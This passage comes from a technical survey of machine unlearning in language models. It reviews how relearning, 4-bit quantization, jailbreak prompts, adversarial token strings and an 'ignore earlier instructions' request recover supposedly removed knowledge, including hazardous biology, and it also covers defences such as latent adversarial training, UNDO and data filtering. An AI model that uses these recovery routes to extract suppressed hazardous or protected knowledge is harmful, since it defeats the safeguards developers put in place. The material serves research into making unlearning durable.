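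The full control is practical with smaller models. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, retrained models without the forgotten images and put them through the same relearning as the unlearned models. The unlearned models then produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained models did for handwritten digits, but every unlearned model produced more for photographs of faces. Only the face results were therefore evidence of hidden knowledge, which researchers could not have known without the retrained models.

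### Recoverability in 2026

Later studies have found the same weakness in newer models and methods. Across the four models in *TRIAGE*, relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by more than five percentage points in 16 cases. On three of the models, accuracy recovered most with the methods that had seemed to cause the most forgetting. Researchers still use Deeb and Roger's questions about historical dates, for example in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes one of several defences against relearning.

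In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They taught a model these details and then made it unlearn some of them. After one version of gradient ascent, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. Yet the researchers recovered up to 97% of the unlearned postcodes by examining the model's next-token scores, without any further training. This test is particularly clean because the postcodes were random. A model that had never learned them could not have revealed them, so the lack of a retrained model for comparison hardly matters. The study covered five methods based on fine-tuning, but not name replacement.

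In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that safety training in commercial models had hidden memorized text from copyrighted books without removing it. These models had been trained to refuse requests for such text, not to forget it.

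## What lower-precision weights bring back

In a relearning test, the extra training may itself have taught the model the answers. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, avoids this problem because it involves no training and no text. Companies and hobbyists routinely quantize models to save memory. Llama-2-7B takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about a quarter of that at 4 bits. In one set of experiments, quantization made unlearned models recite the Harry Potter novels again, though later studies disagree about how often this happens.

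### How rounding hides a small change

The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on an evenly spaced grid:

Q(w) = Δ·Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group of weights that the software rounds together. The step Δ is the distance between neighbouring grid values.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which max|w| is 200. Real weights are far smaller, but the arithmetic is the same. The quantization step is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128, or about 1.56, at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raises two weights by 2.

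| Weight | Rounded to 4 bits | Rounded to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30, raised to 32 | 25, stays at 25 | 29.7, becomes 31.3 |
| 37, raised to 39 | 25, becomes 50 | 37.5, becomes 39.1 |

At 4 bits, the first change disappears. The second weight starts close to 37.5, the boundary between rounding to 25 and rounding to 50, so the same small change moves it a whole step. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 2 has a 2/25, or 8%, chance of crossing one. Most changes much smaller than the step therefore disappear, but not all of them, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict when they write that a change must exceed the step to show up after rounding.

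Unlearning usually changes a model's weights very little. The common benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while the pretraining of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003. Many methods also penalize the model for losing knowledge of the retain set, which keeps the weights close to their old values. If most weights round to the same values before and after unlearning, the rounded unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original, which still contains knowledge of the book. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared weights before and after unlearning and found that typical changes were too small to change the values the weights rounded to. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) gives the same explanation.

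Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how small the changes have to be. Suppose that unlearning changes all n weights by the same amount δ, and that this raises the loss on the retain set by about ½nFδ², where F is the loss's average sensitivity to a weight. If the developer allows the loss to rise by at most ε, then

δ ≤ √(2ε/(nF)).

For a Llama model with 8.03 billion weights, an ε of 0.02 and an F of about 1, the limit is 0.0000022 per weight. The narrowest step in a common 4-bit format is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times larger. The estimate is rough because real changes are not spread evenly, but it agrees with the measurements. In the existing methods tested, the typical change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the step. If the weights were evenly spread, changes of that size would move only about 0.1% to 2% of them across a rounding boundary.

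### The novels at 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues used the Harry Potter part of the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. They unlearned the novels with six versions of gradient ascent and NPO, then rounded the weights. Two versions also trained on the fan wiki, and two others used a KL penalty to keep the model's predictions on the wiki steady. Each cell below gives the full-precision score, then the 4-bit score.

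| Model | Reproducing the novels' text | Questions on the novels | Questions on the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, wiki training | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
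| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
| NPO, wiki training | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

At full precision, the two models with a KL penalty reproduced the novels' text about as poorly as the retrained model. When rounded to 4 bits, they recited most of what the rounded original could. On a scale where the rounded retrained model is 0% and the rounded original is 100%, recall of the memorized wording was 86% for gradient ascent and 80% for NPO.

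Rounding also reversed the side effects of unlearning. Both models answered wiki questions much better at 4 bits than at full precision, and about as well as the original model rounded to 4 bits. The statistical trace of training also returned, with PrivLeak scores within 0.1 points of the rounded original's. Losing the changes made by unlearning would explain such a close match, while a general improvement in the models' ability to write would not.

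The 8-bit results also fit the arithmetic. On this finer grid, the two models scored 12.4 and 11.7 for wording, no higher than at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more sophisticated 4-bit methods, brought back about as much as simple rounding did on the benchmark's news articles.

Not every model recovered. The model unlearned with plain gradient ascent still scored zero because the method had wrecked it. The one unlearned with gradient ascent and wiki training regained little of the novels' wording, although its score on questions about them rose from 2.9 to 33.7.

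#### What the 83% measures

Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods that try to protect the model's usefulness, unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. For gradient ascent with a KL penalty, tested on the novels, they give 13% and about 89%. These figures match the unlearned model's score for wording divided by the original model's at the same precision (13.0/99.8 and 75.6/85.3).

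This kind of ratio is calculated without subtracting what a retrained model would score. This matters little for wording, where the retrained model would "keep" only 14% at full precision and 16% at 4 bits. For questions about the novels, it would "keep" 49% and 65%, so a high percentage there is much weaker evidence about unlearning.

Rounding to 4 bits lowers the original model's knowledge score from 59.4 to 36.8. The four methods that protect usefulness score between 31.9 and 34.6 after rounding, so they are close to the highest score one could expect. The rounded retrained model scores 24.1, which leaves a gap of only 12.7 points between full knowledge and none from the novels, compared with 71.7 points for wording. The 95% confidence intervals that Lee and colleagues calculated for knowledge scores could be 14 points wide, so the recovery of knowledge is much less certain than the recovery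 of wording.

#### Why this points to suppression

Rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights. It makes no use of the novels, so it can't add information about them. In the notation that Deeb and Roger use to define removal,

I(Q(w); Y) ≤ I(w; Y),

where Y is a fact or passage the model should have unlearned. The rounded weights can't reveal more about Y than the unrounded ones did. If a rounded model recites a page of Harry Potter that the retrained model cannot, the information needed to produce that page was in the unlearned weights all along.

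The test also includes a control that many prompt and relearning experiments lack, a model retrained without the novels. Rounding that model's weights left its wording score at about 14, so rounding doesn't make a model recite novels it never trained on. Suppression is the only reasonable explanation for the results from the two models with a KL penalty.

These models had learned the novels through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Zhang and colleagues also tested knowledge from pretraining, using RWKU, a benchmark that covers 200 famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about them from 76.4 to 27.6, and rounding raised it to 49.3. With NPO, rounding raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7. For a model trained to say it didn't know, rounding raised the score from 25.7 to 47.3. The recovery was therefore smaller than for the novels' wording, but it was not limited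 to recently memorized text.

### Making the changes larger

If the changes vanish because they are too small, larger ones should survive. Zhang and colleagues tried this with SURE (Saliency-Based Unlearning with a Large Learning Rate). The method calculates how strongly the forgetting loss depends on each module, such as an attention head or one of the blocks between attention layers. It then trains only the highest-scoring modules and freezes the rest to limit the damage. For the novels, they trained the top 1% or 10% of modules at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the usual rate.

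The table gives scores at 4 bits.

| Method | Reproducing the novels' text | Questions on the novels | Questions on the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |
| The same with SURE | 16.4 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
| The same with SURE | 16.1 | 36.9 | 34.9 |

SURE kept recall of the novels' wording close to the retrained model's level, but it limited knowledge of them less. The NPO version still answered questions about the novels as well as the original model did after rounding. Both versions lost about 15 points on the wiki questions, and their PrivLeak scores of about −59 show that a trace of training remained.

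Other drawbacks depended on the method. When Zhang and colleagues added SURE to gradient ascent with wiki training, the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a truthfulness test and from 6.7 to zero on general trivia. They describe SURE as a first attempt that is very sensitive to its settings. Sadhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't resolve the underlying conflict, because the need to protect the retain set also limits how far a developer can raise the learning rate.

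### Later tests disagree

In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran the same six methods on the Harry Potter novels. Lowering the precision of the weights did not bring back the novels' wording.

| Model | Novels' text, full precision | Novels' text, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
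| Gradient ascent, wiki training | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| NPO, wiki training | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 51.4 | 38.7 |

Abitante and colleagues' results on the novels are inconsistent with the idea that rounding hides small changes, although they describe their results as consistent with it. If rounding had erased the unlearning, the score for gradient ascent with a KL penalty would have returned to near 94.8, but it stayed at zero. The four methods that protect usefulness also scored lower on questions about the novels at 4 bits than at full precision, as the original model did.

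Different settings probably explain much of the disagreement. At full precision, NPO with a KL penalty scored 12.4 for wording in one study and 51.4 in the other, so the two teams were rounding very different models. Within the paper by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent with a KL penalty scores 13.0 at full precision in one table and 23.8 in another, and both tables give 75.6 at 4 bits. The rise is large in both tables, but another training run would probably not show exactly the same recovery.

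Sadhu and colleagues found little recovery on the novels either. No model's score rose by more than 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of these models also scored close to zero on the material they were meant to retain, so the result is weak evidence about whether the novels were gone.

Their test on hazardous biology is more informative. Gradient ascent cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.3% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, and rounding to 4 bits raised it only to 31.0%. This fits poorly with their explanation that rounding erases the small weight changes made by unlearning. If rounding had erased them, accuracy should have returned to nearly that of the original model rounded to 4 bits.

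The boundary cases may explain why it didn't. In the earlier example, a change of 2 has an 8% chance of moving a weight by 25, so the average change is still 2. Rounding therefore turns many small changes into a few large ones without altering the average. When billions of small changes push the model's output in the same direction, part of their effect could survive even though most weights return to their old values. The size of the changes alone doesn't predict how much knowledge a model will recover.

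How developers store the changes also affects whether forgotten knowledge returns. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) kept a 4-bit model fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to unlearn some of TOFU's invented authors. When they simulated rounding the adapter to 4 bits, the accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 2.8% to 26.2% on the forgotten authors and barely changed on the others. When they merged the adapter into the model before rounding, the recovery disappeared.

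They also report that 8-bit rounding was harmless, but their figures cast doubt on this. A model that still answered 63.6% of the questions about the forgotten authors at full precision scored zero at 8 bits. It had forgotten little, so the simulated rounding probably damaged its ability to answer.

Lower precision brings back less with some newer methods. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) describes a method that makes large changes to a small part of the model, and 4-bit rounding brought back little or nothing on the three models tested. *KUDA* (2026), which shifts a model's hidden states, reports no consistent recovery on the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 0.87 for wording and 25.48 for knowledge on the novels at 4 bits, both slightly lower than at full precision.

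### Would rounding restore the WHP model's knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues did not include name replacement in their main comparison, and there appears to be no published test of the WHP model at 4 bits. The "WHP" in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues leaves the weights unchanged, so its results can't substitute for that test.

The training settings suggest that the WHP model is vulnerable. Eldan and Russinovich used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, and their published results stop at 120 updates. If they used Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for this work, each update would typically move a weight by no more than about the learning rate, and 120 updates would move it by at most about 0.00012. That is a seventh of the narrowest 4-bit step that Sadhu and colleagues calculated for a Llama model of similar size, so most of the WHP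 model's weights would round to the same values as the original's.

It is less certain that the knowledge would come back, because much of the forgetting in the biology test survived equally small changes. The experiment would be easy to run, since both models are public. Someone could round their weights and compare their answers to the same questions before and after. Questions about minor details of the novels would be the most useful, because the web rarely covers them.

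## Methods designed to make removal last

Name replacement trains a model on an estimate of what a retrained model would predict. A better estimate would bring the unlearned model's answers closer to the retrained model's, but might not remove anything more from the unlearned model's weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, a perfect estimate, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

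### Why perfect labels are not enough

The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model is what retraining from scratch without the Korean text would produce. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained.

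The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have forgotten Korean perfectly. But when the researchers trained it and the English-only model on Korean text for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to match the same English-only probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment on forgetting multiplication and division gave the same pattern.

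Both models were trained to imitate the same teacher, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Name replacement starts from the original model's weights, so knowledge of Harry Potter could have remained in them even if the labels had been flawless. To last, a method has to change more than the model's outputs or start from weights that were never trained on the book. We don't know how large the effect would be for a novel, because Korean made up half of this model's training text, while a novel is a tiny part of a commercial model's.

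### Training against recovery

One approach includes recovery attempts in training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses targeted latent adversarial training (LAT). A prompt that brings back suppressed knowledge does so by changing the model's hidden states. LAT changes those states directly, without such a prompt, in two alternating steps.

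1. A program adds a list of numbers, δ, to the hidden states and adjusts it to make the original Harry Potter text as likely as possible. A limit on the size of δ keeps the change small.
2. With δ still in place, training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts generic text anyway.

If f is the part of the model before the change and g the part after it, the program first looks for

δ* = the δ that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), original text), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

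and training then lowers L(g(f(x) + δ*), generic text). Here x is the prompt, L is the loss and ε is the size limit. Sheshadri and colleagues usually changed four evenly spaced layers at once. This kind of search is easier than a search for prompts, because hidden states can change gradually while a prompt can only change by whole tokens.

For Harry Potter, they added LAT to a contrastive version of name replacement. This version also penalizes the original text and mixes in ordinary conversations to protect general ability. They then ran the Familiarity test with the kinds of prompts Lynch and colleagues used. The general-knowledge column gives the share of correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The other columns give Familiarity scores, where lower is better.

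| Model | General knowledge | Spanish | Jailbreak prompts | Plot summary added | Text sample added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.467 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Name replacement | 0.463 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive version | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive version with LAT | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

On the basic test, with nothing added to the prompt, the original model scored 0.533 and the model trained with name replacement scored 0.044. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) lowered the score further.

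Ordinary name replacement accounts for most of the drop in every column. LAT helped most when the prompt included a plot summary, cutting the contrastive version's score by two thirds. The Spanish result is more informative than the one from Lynch and colleagues because here the original model scored higher in Spanish than in English.

LAT lowered the MMLU score by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for ordinary name replacement. Guessing would score 25%, so LAT reduced the original model's lead over guessing by about 13%.

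All five tests use Familiarity, and this training directly penalizes the vocabulary that Familiarity counts. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results on the trivia questions where the WHP model had matched the original, and they did not try relearning or lower precision on Harry Potter. They also had no retrained model for comparison. Such a model, after reading a plot summary, would probably mention more of the books than these scores indicate.

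The researchers tested relearning on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, using gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without LAT. They retrained each unlearned model on the same two examples up to 20 times. On average, this closed 74.7% of the performance gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it. Two examples can't have supplied the answers, so most of the knowledge had survived with or without LAT. The researchers say their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the parts of a model responsible for unwanted behaviour.

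*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to facts about famous people. The table gives word-overlap scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | Questions on the target | Questions on related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| The same, trained against recovery | 19.5 | 69.4 |

General ability hardly changed, but the model lost another eight points on related subjects. For a fantasy novel, those subjects might include its films or other fantasy series. Yuan and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would bring the knowledge back. These strings raised the scores of ordinary unlearned models about twice as much as they raised the scores of models trained against recovery.

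Forgetting improved even when they added a small random change to the hidden states instead of searching for a harmful one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training with noise rather than from blocking particular routes to the knowledge.

### Changes that relearning does not reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers a reason why relearning works so quickly. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, but they don't vary independently. Most of the variation between passages lies along a few directions, called dominant components, and the rest is spread over many minor components.

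The researchers measured how the states inside Llama-3.1-8B moved during unlearning and relearning. Unlearning mostly moved them along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Changes along minor components were smaller but lasted better. The explanation is that many texts share the dominant components, so training on any related text pushes the model back along them. In a simplified theory of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses is

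1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the amount of variation along the component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose that cσ² is 0.05 for one component and 0.0005 for another. After 60 steps, relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average hidden state and the most dominant components before it calculates the unlearning loss, which directs training towards the minor components. The evaluation used Deeb and Roger's questions about the dates of historical events. The model was retrained on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested on the rest.

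The base method below makes the output of each layer's memory-like part as different as possible from the original. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant directions from each weight update. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | General knowledge | Dates after unlearning | Dates after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 68.4 | not tested |
| Base method | 60.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
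| With MCU | 61.5 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
| With CIR | 64.6 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| With both | 63.8 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

MCU made little difference by itself. CIR accounted for most of the effect, and the combination left the model at 30.9% after retraining, about six points above guessing. In Deeb and Roger's experiment with invented birth years, a model that had never learned them reached 31.2% after similar retraining. The facts differ, but 30.9% is roughly what one would expect if the dates in the CIR test were gone. Llama had learned those dates in pretraining, and earlier methods had failed to remove them. The procedure lowered general knowledge by 1.3 points.

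This is the best result so far on facts from pretraining, but the researchers did not test books. They left jailbreak prompts and lower precision to future work. The dates are also unrelated to one another, unlike the events in a novel.

*SAUL* (2026) gives some idea of how much related knowledge a model can lose when it is made to resist relearning a book. Its method is one of a family that looks for weights where a small further change won't bring the knowledge back. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, the model scored zero for the novels' wording and 0.8 on questions about them, where the retrained model scored 28.9. Its score on the fan wiki was 48.3, down from the original model's 66.9. This damage may be partly because the researchers aimed for a score of about 5 on the novels, far below what perfect unlearning requires. A rival method came within about two points of the retrained model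 on PrivLeak but scored only 39.0 on the wiki.

### Moving the behaviour to a new network

The Korean experiment suggests a more drastic solution, unlearning first and then training a new network to imitate the unlearned model. Lee, Foote and colleagues did this with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's next-token probabilities. Their teacher was an unlearned model, and their student started with random weights. Because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, knowledge that remains in the teacher but never appears in those outputs should not carry over.

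The students relearned Korean and arithmetic much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the material. Results were worse when unlearning had worked poorly on the teacher. After RMU, for example, the arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it should have forgotten, and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it should have kept. After another method, the corresponding figures were 1.3% and 80%.

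Distillation can leave out knowledge that doesn't appear in the teacher model's outputs, but the student learns whatever does appear. The WHP model still answers trivia about Harry Potter, so a student trained on its answers to such questions would learn the same facts.

Training a student from scratch costs about as much as retraining. To reduce the cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues damage the unlearned model and repair it. Their method, UNDO, first mixes the weights with random noise:

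θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is the noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old weights it replaces. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it performs almost as well on the material it should keep. More damage means slower relearning and a longer repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. If the same proportion held for Llama-2-7B, UNDO would take at least 110,000 GPU-hours, compared with one or two for name replacement. Its advantage over retraining is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, because the distillation uses unlabelled text.

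A lower-compute run on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, used text equal to 0.015% of its pretraining data. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between resisting relearning and preserving MMLU scores. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short. They judged success by relearning and did not test books, jailbreak prompts or lower numerical precision.

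Distillation into the existing weights gives much weaker assurance. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a version of itself that has been instructed not to answer, then tests it on 500 Harry Potter questions. With those instructions in its prompt, the original model scored 4.5, but a request to ignore earlier instructions raised its score to 37.6. The same request raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3, because its prompt contained no instructions to ignore. This doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, since the bilingual model in the Korean experiment would also have passed a test of its outputs.

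### Choosing what to unlearn

A method that erased its forget set completely would still fail if the forget set were wrong. When a publisher names a book, a developer has to turn that name into training text, which is difficult because pieces of a famous book are scattered across the web. Jha and colleagues tested several ways of turning names into training text in a benchmark with 4,616 songs and 50 books.

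For each model, the researchers picked 50 works that it could partly recite. They built one forget set by searching a pretraining corpus for documents with similar words. Another consisted of the same passages used in the test, which is unrealistic but shows the best a search could achieve. They then counted how many 100-character passages the model could still continue correctly, both from the requested works and from all the others. The table gives averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

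| Forget set | Unlearning method | Fewer passages, requested works | Fewer passages, other works | Questions on the works' content | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −1.5 points | −0.2 points |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
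| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 | −5.9 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. UNDIAL lowers the logit of the correct next token in the original model's predictions, then trains the model to match the adjusted predictions.

The same search results led to 10.5% forgetting with one method and 98.2% with another, so a forget set has to be judged together with the method that uses it. UNDIAL looks best because it stopped nearly all recitation of the works targeted for removal and left most knowledge of their content in place, though it also stopped more than four fifths of the recitation of untargeted works.

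Jha and colleagues suspect that this happens because different works share phrases and sources. The training format may also be responsible. Each example in the forget set was 100 characters followed by the next 100, and the retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text. Nothing in the training encouraged the models to keep reciting other songs and books, so they may have learned to stop reciting in general. That would be suppression, but the study did not include a relearning test, which could show it.

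The results also provide less evidence about novels than one would expect from a benchmark of 50 books. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 requested works contained 8,513 test passages, one starting every ten characters. That is about 85,000 characters in total, much less than one full-length novel, so most of the works must have been songs.

The right forget set for a novel depends on what the publisher wants. To stop recitation, the developer needs to include the novel, its excerpts and its popular quotations, but can leave out most retellings of the plot because they use different words. Removing the story as well, as Eldan and Russinovich wanted to do, requires adding the retellings, so the forget set grows to include reviews, fan pages and articles about the films. These are also the sources of much of what a model should still know.

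Searching for matching text doesn't prove where a passage came from, either. Some songs released after Jha and colleagues' corpus was collected already had matches in it. About 20% of the words in "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, fell within matching runs of seven or more words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Unlearning every match for the song would also affect the poem.

### Leaving the book out of pretraining

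Before training a model, a developer can filter the book out of the data. Most evidence on how well this lasts comes from research on dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. That was more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a smaller advantage for removing whole documents. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the missing ability after this removal took 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU. When the researchers removed only the relevant tokens from each document, it took 13 times as many. The advantage over RMU grew with model size. Filtering by token would also suit a novel, since a developer could delete a passage of the novel quoted in a newspaper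 article and keep the rest of the article.

A model trained on filtered data can still learn the missing material later, so resistance to fine-tuning is not quite the same as removal. *DETER* (2026) filtered the data and also applied gradient ascent to the unwanted subject during pretraining. This more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning compared with filtering alone, with limited loss of other abilities. The resulting model is harder to teach the subject than one that never trained on it. That is useful for dangerous biology, but a publisher does not need this extra resistance for a book such as Harry Potter.

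The main difficulty with filtering is finding all the relevant text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the targeted documents but removed more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of what it removed was on the subject. A book's own text is easier to recognize than a subject, so filtering out a few novels should remove far less unrelated text. The same paper describes an alternative called knowledge localization, which steers unwanted material into a chosen set of weights during training, which the developer can delete later. Earlier versions worked even when the developer had labelled only half of the unwanted text. Like filtering, knowledge localization has to be in place before training begins.

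#### Can a model recite a book it never read?

A model may still produce a text after exact copies are filtered out of its training data. When Liu and colleagues deleted passages and retrained models without them, the models still completed about 40% of those passages, though the researchers found no case in which a model had composed the missing text by itself.

They also tried to cause the effect deliberately. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. They then fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on these versions. When they replaced half the tokens at random, even the smallest model learned to write the original text word for word. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case often worked too, and larger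 models generally did better.

A careless filter could therefore miss badly scanned or retyped copies of a novel, and a model might reconstruct the text from them. Scattered quotations seem less likely to allow this. The experiment's closest imitation of them was overlapping pieces of the text surrounded by random tokens. The models mostly failed to reassemble the text from pieces of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with pieces of 100.

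The 40% figure probably overstates the risk for a novel. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on another model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that the passages it had memorized included many software licences and other standard notices. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact version leaves the others behind. An ordinary page in the middle of a novel has few near-copies apart from other copies of the book.
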